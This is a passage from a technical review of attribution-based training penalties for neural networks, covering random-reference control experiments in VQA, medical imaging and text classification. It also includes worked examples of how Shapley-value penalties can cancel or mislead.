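Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on VQA-CPv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. The common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in the training set but less frequent in the test set. A network that answers from the wording of the question alone therefore does well in training and badly on the test.

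They fine-tuned UpDn, a trained question-answering network, with two penalties on gradients. HINT is the ranking penalty of Selvaraju and colleagues. SCR, from Wu and Mooney (2019), applies when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, and also when the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

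| Reference | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human scores | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Inverted scores (one minus the human score) | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random scores, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random scores, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

Every reference raised test accuracy by eight or nine points, and the choice of reference changed it by at most 0.2 points. On about 90% of questions, HINT networks trained on human scores and those trained on the other references were either both right or both wrong.

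Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the network forgetting some of what it learned in training. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, and most of the improvement on the test came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with human scores and to 67.2% with inverted ones. A network that answers "no" less often will do better on a test set where "yes" is more common, whichever part of the image it uses. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT with human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

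To test this explanation, they replaced the attribution penalty with a term that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0).$$

BCE is the cross-entropy for yes-or-no targets, $p$ is the network's score for an answer and $y$ is the correct score. This term uses no annotations, yet applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on the test. The loss is smallest at $p=y/(1+\lambda)$, which scales down all the scores without changing which answer ranks first. The gain therefore probably came from the disturbance during fine-tuning rather than from the solution that minimises the loss.

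The human scores did have some effect. The rank correlation between HINT's attributions and the human scores rose from 0.011 to 0.102, about twice the value with random scores. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones, but the original network scored 47.2%, so the human scores added less than one point. SCR's overall accuracy doesn't show the difference between human and random scores because the random version made up the loss on yes/no questions.

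Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that such tests often use image features that lack the information needed to answer the question. A reference cannot help a network use an object that is missing from its input features. Reich and Schultz found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this missing information. The null result on VQA-CPv2 therefore applies to the methods and image features tested, and does not rule out a benefit from references elsewhere.

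### Better accuracy without better attributions

If a reference works by changing what a network relies on, the networks that improve most under distribution shift should usually have attributions closer to the reference. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. It did not include training with random masks, so its evidence about the cause is indirect.

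One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital datasets. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one dataset, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray as the spurious feature. Masks marked the relevant parts of each image, using a circle that excluded the edges for the heart task and boxes around the signs of disease for pneumonia.

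Viviano and colleagues compared several ways of using the masks:

- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's internal activations on an image and on a copy with shuffled background pixels.
- Training only on copies with shuffled backgrounds, with no penalty.

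The overlap in the table compares the mask with an equal-sized set of the pixels with the largest gradients. It is 0 if the two sets share no pixels and 1 if they are identical.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
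| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but classified no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but less overlap than ordinary training. On the heart task, shuffling the backgrounds gave the highest average AUC without improving the overlap, although its results varied widely between runs. AUC and overlap rose together in an artificial task where the spurious feature was a box in a corner of the image.

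The location of the spurious feature may explain the difference. A mask can exclude a box in the corner, but two hospitals' images may differ in contrast or sharpness inside the lungs, and no mask can remove those differences. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that confounding features may lie inside the masks and that they tested only small datasets with large shifts. Their results are a reason not to treat closer agreement with a mask as evidence of why accuracy improved.

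### A method that needed real annotations

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS in response to the finding that random references worked as well as human ones. They used the human scores to split the objects in each image into important and unimportant ones, and added four objectives to the task loss. In the formulas, $f$ gives the probability of each answer, $y$ is the correct answer, $x_e$ is the image with only the important objects, and $x_u$ is the image with only the unimportant ones.

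- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly from the important objects alone. The loss is $-\log f_y(x_e)$.
- Uncertainty: the network should have no preferred answer when it receives only the unimportant objects. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between a uniform distribution and $f(x_u)$.
- Invariance: unimportant objects should have attributions of zero. This is the absolute penalty on scaled attributions.
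- Alignment: attributions should have the same pattern as the human scores. This is the cosine penalty.

In VisFIS, only the invariance and alignment objectives use attributions. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the network on incomplete images, so VisFIS is more than an attribution penalty.

They tested it on three datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, whose questions are about computer-generated scenes. To create a distribution shift, they grouped questions by their opening words and put 80% of each group on one side of the split and 20% on the other. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in per cent.

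| Training | CLEVR-XAI, same distribution | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random objects removed, no annotations | 71.72 | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS, human annotations | 72.82 | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

Human annotations improved accuracy on every dataset, and random ones lowered it. VisFIS also raised accuracy on unshifted data, which would not be expected if it only made the network forget common answers. These results are much better evidence that the content of the annotations matters.

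The size of the benefit is less clear. On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, human annotations beat random ones by 10.5 points, but part of that gap came from the harm done by the random annotations. The gain over ordinary training was 6.98 points. Removing random objects from the training images, which needs no annotations, gained 2.28 points, so only the other 4.70 needed the human annotations. The original split was also favourable. When Ying and colleagues divided the questions in three other ways, VisFIS gained 2.4 to 3.4 points over ordinary training.

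Five earlier methods, including HINT and SCR, scored between 35.38% and 38.25% on shifted CLEVR-XAI data, all below the 39.08% from removing random objects.

### Which objectives depended on the annotations

Ying and colleagues tested each objective alone, then trained the full method with random annotations for one objective at a time. On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, ordinary training scored 36.80% and the full method scored 43.78%.

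| Objective | Used alone | Full method with this objective randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 36.70 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 41.87 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 44.20 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 39.58 |

Randomising the reference for sufficiency removed the whole gain. The network saw the same arbitrary set of objects from an image throughout training and had to give the correct answer from them. When none of those objects was relevant, it could do so only by memorising the image or guessing from the question. The annotation-free version, which removed different objects each time, helped. Whether a random control helps or harms can therefore depend on whether its reference is fixed or redrawn.

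Randomising alignment lowered performance by 4.20 points, which suggests that matching the human scores contributed something through the attributions. Randomising invariance did no harm, so it made no difference here which objects the penalty covered, even though invariance is the closest of the four objectives to the original penalty on irrelevant features. Ying and colleagues did not report the full method without invariance, so the objective may have acted as a general regulariser or had no effect in this combination. They also did not test it alone with random annotations, so its gain of about two points when used alone could come from the annotations or from general regularisation.

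The gains from the separate objectives add up to about 12.5 points, but the full method gains only 6.98, so the objectives' effects must partly overlap. Sufficiency and alignment together scored 41.63%, almost the same as alignment alone.

This is not direct evidence for training on Shapley values, because the final method used plain gradients. They had given higher accuracy than expected gradients when combined with all the objectives. The closest control for a Shapley-style attribution is the randomised gene graph that Erion and colleagues used with expected gradients.

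### Agreement, faithfulness and accuracy

The best network's attributions did not agree better with people than those of an ordinarily trained network. Ying and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, using the attribution method that had proved most faithful on CLEVR-XAI rather than the one in the loss. The correlation was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. It was 0.37 when alignment was the only added objective, but accuracy on shifted data was lower than with VisFIS. Across all their CLEVR-XAI networks, the correlation between average agreement and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

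They then grouped four million individual predictions by how faithful their attributions were, measured with sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Among the most faithful attributions, a prediction was about 90% likely to be correct if the attribution agreed fully with the human scores, and about 12.5% likely if it agreed least. Among unfaithful attributions, agreement had almost no relationship with correctness.

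This fits the idea that a network tends to be right when it actually uses the objects that people consider important. But the analysis is a correlation across predictions, so it does not show that making an attribution more plausible would correct a wrong answer. An easy question could produce a correct answer, a faithful attribution and good agreement all at once.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of "right reasoning" could identify networks that would stay accurate under a distribution shift. The measures were accuracy when only the important objects remain, confidence when only the unimportant ones remain, and how often the answer stays the same when unimportant objects change. They calculated all three on unshifted data for 100 networks and compared them with accuracy on shifted data.

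| Measured on unshifted data | Correlation with accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with important objects only | 0.333 |
| Stability when unimportant objects change | 0.157 |
| Confidence with unimportant objects only | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all three measures | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the three measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. Training without annotations can improve these measures too. VisFIS raised accuracy on images showing only the important objects from 48.82% to 76.65%, but removing random objects during training raised it to 73.59%, so most of the improvement came from practice with incomplete images. A high score on these measures therefore does not show that a network learned from the reference, and a random control needs to be tested on them as well as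 on accuracy.

### Text classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with language models have given similarly mixed results. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, to match their attention weights to words that people had highlighted. For the control, they chose the same number of words at random but avoided the highlighted ones where possible, so their random reference was close to a deliberately wrong one.

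Random words often helped as much as human highlights when used as the reference. BERT trained on 500 film reviews had an average F1 score of 0.74 without a penalty and 0.92 with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whichever reference was used. With an absolute penalty, the score was 0.92 for random words and 0.81 for human highlights. Each figure averages three runs, and the scores without a penalty were unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The network without a penalty also had a learning rate five times that of the networks with the absolute penalty, which may account for part of their gain.

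Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty adds noise that prevents overfitting. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so a network could reduce its training loss only by memorising examples. The ordinary BERT model began to overfit after about 100 steps, while the penalised models did not. The loss curves for human and random references looked similar.

Human highlights did better when the training data contained a strong spurious feature. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some of the 500 film reviews, using exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. These are BERT's F1 scores on unmodified reviews when they altered 75% of the training reviews.

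| Penalty | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Squared | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Absolute | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The random words never included the added punctuation marks, so both references discouraged attention to those marks. The advantage of human highlights must come from the words people highlighted. But when the test reviews had the opposite punctuation, with question marks in positive reviews, BERT's F1 score stayed at 0.01 or below with every penalty. The networks had learned to use the words but still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted.

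SHAP values calculated after training barely changed. When DeBERTa was trained on all the training data from a set of short film reviews, the Kullback–Leibler penalty raised the agreement between its attention and the human highlights from 0.53 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. The agreement between its SHAP values and the highlights went from 0.57 to 0.56. An attention penalty can evidently bring attention closer to human highlights without doing the same for Shapley attributions, so these results may not apply to a penalty on Shapley values.

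Kamp and colleagues provide indirect evidence against a simple link between what the highlights contain and the gain. They measured how well a network could classify each text from the highlighted words alone. Highlights that scored well were no more likely to improve accuracy when used in training.

Random controls can also contain useful information by accident. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), language models were fine-tuned to rate conversations, with written explanations attached to the ratings. Real explanations worked best, but most random replacements still beat training without explanations. Random dictionary words gave little or no benefit. Words drawn from all the real explanations helped, and words drawn only from explanations with the same rating helped more. Words from same-rating explanations are associated with the correct answer, so they are not a fully uninformative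 control.

### A control design to copy

The following versions should all start from the same networks and train for the same number of steps, with the same examples in each batch. Keeping the examples the same matters because Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT appeared to improve accuracy on VQAv2 when they fine-tuned on the whole training set, but lowered it when they used only the annotated examples.

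| Version | Reference or change | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No penalty | Gains from extra training |
| Real | The actual reference | – |
| Fixed random | Random marks, drawn once per example | Gains from any fixed target |
| Redrawn random | New random marks every epoch | Gains from general regularisation |
| Inverted | Relevant and irrelevant features exchanged | Gains that do not depend on which features are marked |
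| No attributions | Irrelevant features removed from or shuffled in training inputs | Gains available from the annotations alone |
| Simple regulariser | Dropout or a penalty on large weights | Gains available without annotations |

1. Give each random reference the same number of marks as the real one. If people marked phrases or whole objects, move the complete phrase or outline to a random position instead of scattering single words or pixels. Don't borrow marks or words only from examples with the same label.

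2. Keep a known spurious feature out of random irrelevance masks. If a mask covers a random 20% of features, it will mark the spurious one in about 20% of examples. Ross and colleagues changed a network's rule by marking the spurious feature in only 5% of examples, so an unrestricted random mask could correct the fault by chance.

3. Average the penalty over the marked features, so that an inverted mask with more marks doesn't automatically have a larger penalty. Then search the same number of learning rates and penalty weights for every version, using the same validation data. A weight chosen for the real reference may be far too large for a random one.

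4. Report accuracy on the training data, on new data from the same source and on shifted data. Break the shifted results down by class or question type, because equal averages can hide different changes, as they did for SCR.

5. Calculate the gain due to the reference as the accuracy of the real version minus that of the best version without real annotations, including the ordinary one. This is a cautious estimate, because the best of several noisy results will tend to be slightly too high.

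6. Repeat every version with the same set of random seeds and compare the results seed by seed. If the differences between two versions have a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points about 80% of the time takes roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds at the usual 5% significance level. For $s=1.5$ and $\delta=2$, this gives five seeds, and two or three more are advisable because the formula is too optimistic for small samples.

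If the real and inverted versions gain equally, as they did with HINT, the gain did not come from the choice of marked features. If the real version beats the random ones but does no better than the version without attributions, the annotations helped but the attribution penalty was unnecessary.

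## How a model can match the reference without relying on the right features

A mismatch penalty can reach zero while the network still uses a feature that the reference explanation marks as irrelevant. Two features are enough to show this. Suppose they always agree in the training data, so the only inputs are $(0,0)$, labelled 0, and $(1,1)$, labelled 1. Feature 1 is the intended feature and feature 2 is spurious. The network starts with the outputs

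$$f(0,0)=0,\qquad f(1,0)=f(0,1)=0.9,\qquad f(1,1)=1 .$$

Either feature alone nearly produces the full output. The task loss does not depend on $f(1,0)$ or $f(0,1)$, because those inputs never occur. For simplicity, treat these two outputs as free parameters that can take any value, and hold $f(0,0)$ and $f(1,1)$ fixed. Let $a$ be what feature 2 adds on its own, and $b$ what it adds once feature 1 is present. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the attribution of feature 2 at $(1,1)$ is the average of the two:

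$$a=f(0,1)-f(0,0)=0.9,\qquad b=f(1,1)-f(1,0)=0.1,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{a+b}{2}=0.5 .$$

The squared penalty $\phi_2^2$ has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to $f(0,1)$ and −0.5 with respect to $f(1,0)$. One gradient step of size 1 gives $f(0,1)=0.4$ and $f(1,0)=1.4$. Now $a=0.4$ and $b=-0.4$, so feature 2 has an attribution of 0 and feature 1 has an attribution of 1. The attributions match the reference exactly and both training predictions are correct, but feature 2 still changes the output by 0.4 on its own.

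The step reduced the error at $(0,1)$, where the right answer is 0, from 0.9 to 0.4, so a decision threshold of 0.5 would now give the right class. But it raised the error at $(1,0)$ from 0.1 to 0.4. The penalty's gradient is now zero, so more training on the same penalty will not remove the remaining errors.

### Effects that cancel

The leftover 0.4 comes from the interaction between the features, $b-a=-0.8$. The gradient step lowered $f(0,1)$ and raised $f(1,0)$ by the same amount, which leaves the interaction unchanged. When the average of $a$ and $b$ reaches zero, each must be half the size of the interaction. The network used in earlier sections had an interaction of only 0.1, so its leftover effects were 0.05. Redundant features have large interactions, and people often use a penalty because a spurious feature duplicates the intended one.

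Limits on the output reduce the problem. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the only solution here is $f(1,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=0$, so the network outputs the value of feature 1. But suppose the outputs are less extreme, with $f(0,0)=0.2$ and $f(1,1)=0.8$. Then $f(1,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=0.4$ also give feature 2 an attribution of zero, although feature 2 raises the output by 0.2 on its own and lowers it by 0.2 when feature 1 is present.

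*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes a family of such cases, using the average over all four inputs instead of a single baseline. The output is $c$ whenever feature 1 equals 1. Otherwise it is $\beta$ if feature 2 equals 1 and $\gamma$ if feature 2 equals 0. At $(1,1)$, feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero whenever $c=\tfrac34\beta+\tfrac14\gamma$. For example, with $c=3$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=0$, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.5, even though the output at $(1,1)$ can't change unless feature 1 changes.

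Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that the same thing happens in regression models, so it does not depend on treating class labels as numbers. In their example, the outputs at $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are $1-6\alpha$, $1+2\alpha$, 1 and 1. At $(1,1)$, feature 1 contributes $\alpha$ on its own and $-\alpha$ after feature 2, so its Shapley value is zero however large $\alpha$ is. They also show that such cases exist among models with a limit on how fast the output can change, and among models that can be differentiated any number of times, so smoothing a network does not rule out cancellation.

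A network trained only on the task would rarely reach exact cancellation by chance, because it requires an exact equality. A penalty makes it more likely, because gradient descent then moves the network towards the point where the equality holds. Counterexamples that look contrived when people inspect finished models are therefore more relevant to training.

Penalising the individual effects before averaging them fixes this. The table compares the networks that gradient descent produces from the same starting network under different penalties on feature 2.

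| Penalty | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Effect of feature 2 alone | Effect after feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Squared average, $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)^2$ | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Only the effect after feature 1, $b^2$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average of the squares, $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only penalising the average of the squared effects removes the dependence on feature 2. This needs no extra computation if each training step draws one random order of the features and squares the effect measured in that order. Ying and colleagues trained with single effects, measured as the change when they removed one object or kept only one. Accuracy was about the same as with Kernel SHAP. However, they used these effects in a cosine penalty on the overall pattern, so the experiment does not show whether penalising each effect prevents cancellation.

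### Credit for features that make no difference

The opposite error is also possible. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and can even rank above relevant ones. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one set that guarantees the prediction when its features are fixed at their current values, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is dropped. Their analysis assumes binary features and gives every combination of values the same probability.

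One of their classifiers outputs feature 2 when feature 1 equals 1, and feature 3 otherwise. At $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 at these values guarantees that output, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.125, because the average includes inputs where feature 1 equals 0, and feature 3 matters there.

The effect on training depends on whether the reference marks a feature as irrelevant for every example or only for some. If feature 3 should never matter, the non-zero value is useful because it shows that the network uses the feature somewhere. A network that ignores the feature everywhere gives it a Shapley value of exactly zero, so the right solution is not penalised. Masks that differ between examples can cause harm. Suppose the classifier is correct, and an annotator rightly marks feature 3 as irrelevant at $(1,0,1)$. The squared penalty is then about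 0.016, and training can reduce it only by moving the network away from the correct function.

Baselines that have the same value of feature 1 as the input would solve this, because feature 3 then doesn't affect the classifier's output on any hybrid input. A plain gradient penalty also avoids the problem in a smooth version of the classifier, $x_1x_2+(1-x_1)x_3$, whose gradient with respect to $x_3$ is zero when $x_1=1$.

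This definition of relevance is open to dispute, since a feature can influence a model without belonging to any minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* supports the definition by linking it to adversarial examples, showing that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of input changes that alters the prediction. That is a good reason to use the definition to explain a single decision, but a penalty on a spurious feature concerns the network's behaviour on many inputs.

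*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that one reason the values are misleading is that the Shapley formula counts every set of features, including some that should not count. But dropping sets can make a training penalty worse. In the opening example, if we count only the order in which feature 1 comes first, the penalty is $b^2$, and the table shows that feature 2 then keeps its full effect of 0.9 on its own.

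### Hybrid inputs outside the data

The opening example also depends on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never occurring in training. The penalty changed the network only on those inputs, so the training predictions could not reveal how it had reached zero. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) identify this reliance on unseen inputs as a general weakness of filling in absent features without regard to the others, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In one of their examples, the third feature is always the product of the first two. Nearly every hybrid input breaks that rule, so the attribution depends on how the model behaves on inputs it has learned little about.

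Researchers have also deliberately trained models to show harmless attributions.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a function on a ring-shaped set of inputs that clearly depends on feature 1, although the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. Similarly, the network after the gradient step depends on feature 2, but if the baselines are the two training inputs, the attribution of feature 2 is zero at both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so a penalty over the whole training set does not detect this dependence.

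Kumar and colleagues consider the conditional value function as an alternative because it averages only over realistic inputs, but they call the choice between the two a catch-22. For a penalty, the conditional version is worse here because a feature that the network ignores still receives attribution if it always agrees with one the network uses (see the first section). The penalty can then reduce the attribution of feature 2 only by making the correct predictions less distinct.

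Expected gradients has the blind spot described in the section on computing Shapley values, even though it does not use hybrid inputs. If the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero wherever $x_1=x_2$, every draw between the two training inputs gives feature 2 an attribution of zero, so squaring each draw's attribution separately does not help.

Some of a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs matters when the goal is to remove a spurious feature. People add the penalty because they expect features 1 and 2 to disagree one day, and then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ will be real inputs. Kumar and colleagues regard behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as irrelevant and misleading when explaining a prediction. Their objection is stronger for hybrids that no future data will resemble, such as a photograph with half its pixels replaced.

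Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that using a wider set of inputs solves the problem. This set, the extended support, contains every combination of the values that the features take separately, which in the example means all four inputs. A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this set if and only if the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in it. After the gradient step, feature 2 has an attribution of 0.2 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Those attributions depend on $a$ and $b$ separately, so they can both be zero only if the output does not depend on feature 2.

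The method shuffles each column of the data table independently and calculates SHAP values on the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also bound the error when these values are small but not zero. If the network has $d$ input features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores that feature approximates the network with an average squared error of less than $d^2\varepsilon$ on the shuffled inputs.

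The bound is weak when there are many features. A constant output of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With 30 features, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.0003. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for Kernel SHAP however badly it approximates the true Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved these results for auditing finished models and did not train on the shuffled attributions.

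For images, shuffling every pixel separately produces noise. A milder version replaces only the marked feature with its value from another training example and penalises the squared change in the output. In the two-feature case, replacing feature 2 gives a difference of $b$ at $(1,1)$ and $-a$ at $(0,0)$. The penalty is therefore the average of squares that worked in the table, and it requires one extra output per example and no Shapley values.

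ActDiff, which did best on the pneumonia task of Viviano and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a network's internal activations.

### Baselines that hide an effect

A penalty also misses any feature that equals its baseline value, like the black mark on a black baseline described earlier. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) give the example of a feature that has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When the feature equals 2, its ideal attribution is 2 if the baseline is zero, but 0 if the baseline is the mean.

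In the opening example, the baseline $(0,0)$ hides feature 2's remaining effect at $(1,1)$, while the baseline $(1,0)$ gives feature 2 an attribution of −0.4. Using both baselines helps only if the penalty treats their attributions separately. Averaging the attributions first gives $(a+3b)/4$, which is zero when $a=0.6$ and $b=-0.2$. Averaging the squared attributions instead gives a penalty that is zero only when $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

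Erion and colleagues' training method already varies the baselines from step to step, and squaring the result of a single draw penalises each baseline separately. Their experiments measured accuracy and robustness, not cancellation between baselines. Varying the baselines cannot help if they all come from data in which the two features agree, because such data never contains the baseline $(1,0)$. That baseline has to come from another source, such as shuffled columns.

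A more principled baseline can be a poor choice for a penalty. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) proposes using real examples whose predictions are close to the model's average. The attributions then explain why a prediction differs from a typical one, and the fixed set removes the variation that random baselines cause. But the two-feature network's average prediction is 0.5, and neither training example has a prediction near that. In a larger dataset, the baseline set would have to change as training changes the predictions. Hentschel also notes that combining an input with a realistic baseline can still produce an unrealistic hybrid.

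### Noise in the estimates

Squaring a noisy attribution also penalises its variance, as the section on computing Shapley values showed, and this affects cancellation. If one draw measures either $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, the average squared penalty is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}=\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

After the gradient step in the opening example, the exact penalty is zero but the last term, the variance, is 0.16, so training continues to reduce the effects of feature 2. The noise is useful for features with a target of zero. Multiplying two independent draws instead would remove the extra term and let the effects cancel again. Kernel SHAP would do the same with enough masks to find the exact average before the penalty squares it.

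With other targets, the same noise can have an unwanted effect on what a network relies on. Suppose two features are both legitimate and either is enough, so that $f(1,0)$, $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,1)$ all equal 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of one half, which matches a reference of one half each. But every draw gives either 1 or 0, so the average penalty is 0.25 per feature. Training can remove this penalty by lowering $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ to 0.5. The exact attributions stay the same, but the network now needs both features for a confident prediction, which makes it less reliable when one is missing. The product of two independent draws is the better choice here.

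### How much an attribution can rule out

The examples so far are special cases of a broader result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers any attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and expected gradients. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The task is to use the attribution at one input to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, for example that it ignores the feature or reacts to it.

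Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by sensitivity and specificity, the chances of a correct decision when the model does and does not react to the feature, respectively, in the worst case among the possible models. Random guessing can always make the two add up to 1. By their theorem, nobody can get a higher sum from the attribution alone.

Even with one input, a model can match the reference attribution without responding correctly to small changes in that input. Suppose the input is 0.1 and the baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The attribution is the output at 0.1 minus the average output over the baselines. If the output is 0 everywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, small changes to the input have no effect, but the attribution still depends on the outputs elsewhere. If those average 0, the attribution is 0. If they average −1.25, the overall average is −1 and the attribution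 is 1. A model's output can also rise steeply at 0.1 while the attribution is 0, if outputs farther away make the average equal to the output at 0.1.

The theorem requires that the baselines include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units are flexible enough. A zero penalty at one training example therefore doesn't guarantee anything about how the network responds to small changes to that example.

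This theorem matters less for training than it may seem to, because a penalty applies to thousands of examples at once and because the theorem concerns the worst possible network, which training may never produce. It is also compatible with the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who show that if a feature's attributions are zero everywhere on the extended support, the network does not rely on that feature.

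Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, without any penalty on attributions. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether that feature's attribution could predict an unusually large change in the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

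The test favours local methods because it involves only small changes. With a watermark on an X-ray, we usually want to know what happens when the watermark is absent, and Shapley values include that comparison. For a continuous feature, though, the experiment suggests caution in relying on a Shapley penalty to control how the model responds to small changes.

Penalties on the sign of an attribution have a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x=1$ the Shapley value is 2, which satisfies a rule that the feature should raise the output, yet increasing or decreasing $x$ from there lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. If the rule is meant to require that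 a higher feature value raises the output, the penalty should act on the gradient, as in *Saliency Learning*.

A reference that only ranks features by attribution can also fail. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever the features' individual values. No model of this form can match a reference that ranks one feature above another, so the penalty would force the network to combine the features differently, even if multiplying them is correct.

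In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. The models that share the prediction and the explanation must be less able to fit random labels than those that share only the prediction. SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can therefore match a given prediction and its SHAP values by adjusting its outputs in very thin slices of the input space, and output anything elsewhere.

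SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. This suggests keeping the network simple, for example with a penalty on large weights, so that it cannot satisfy the mismatch penalty only at the training examples. But a penalty needs much more than informative SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues give an example of a depth-two tree that uses a feature whose SHAP value is zero.

Günther and colleagues also analyse the case in the opening example, where two features are always equal. They prove that SHAP is not informative for the functions they consider, because changing a function's outputs away from the data can produce the required attributions without changing any prediction on the data. Limiting complexity does not solve this, since these functions are constant within each cell of a grid that can be coarse.

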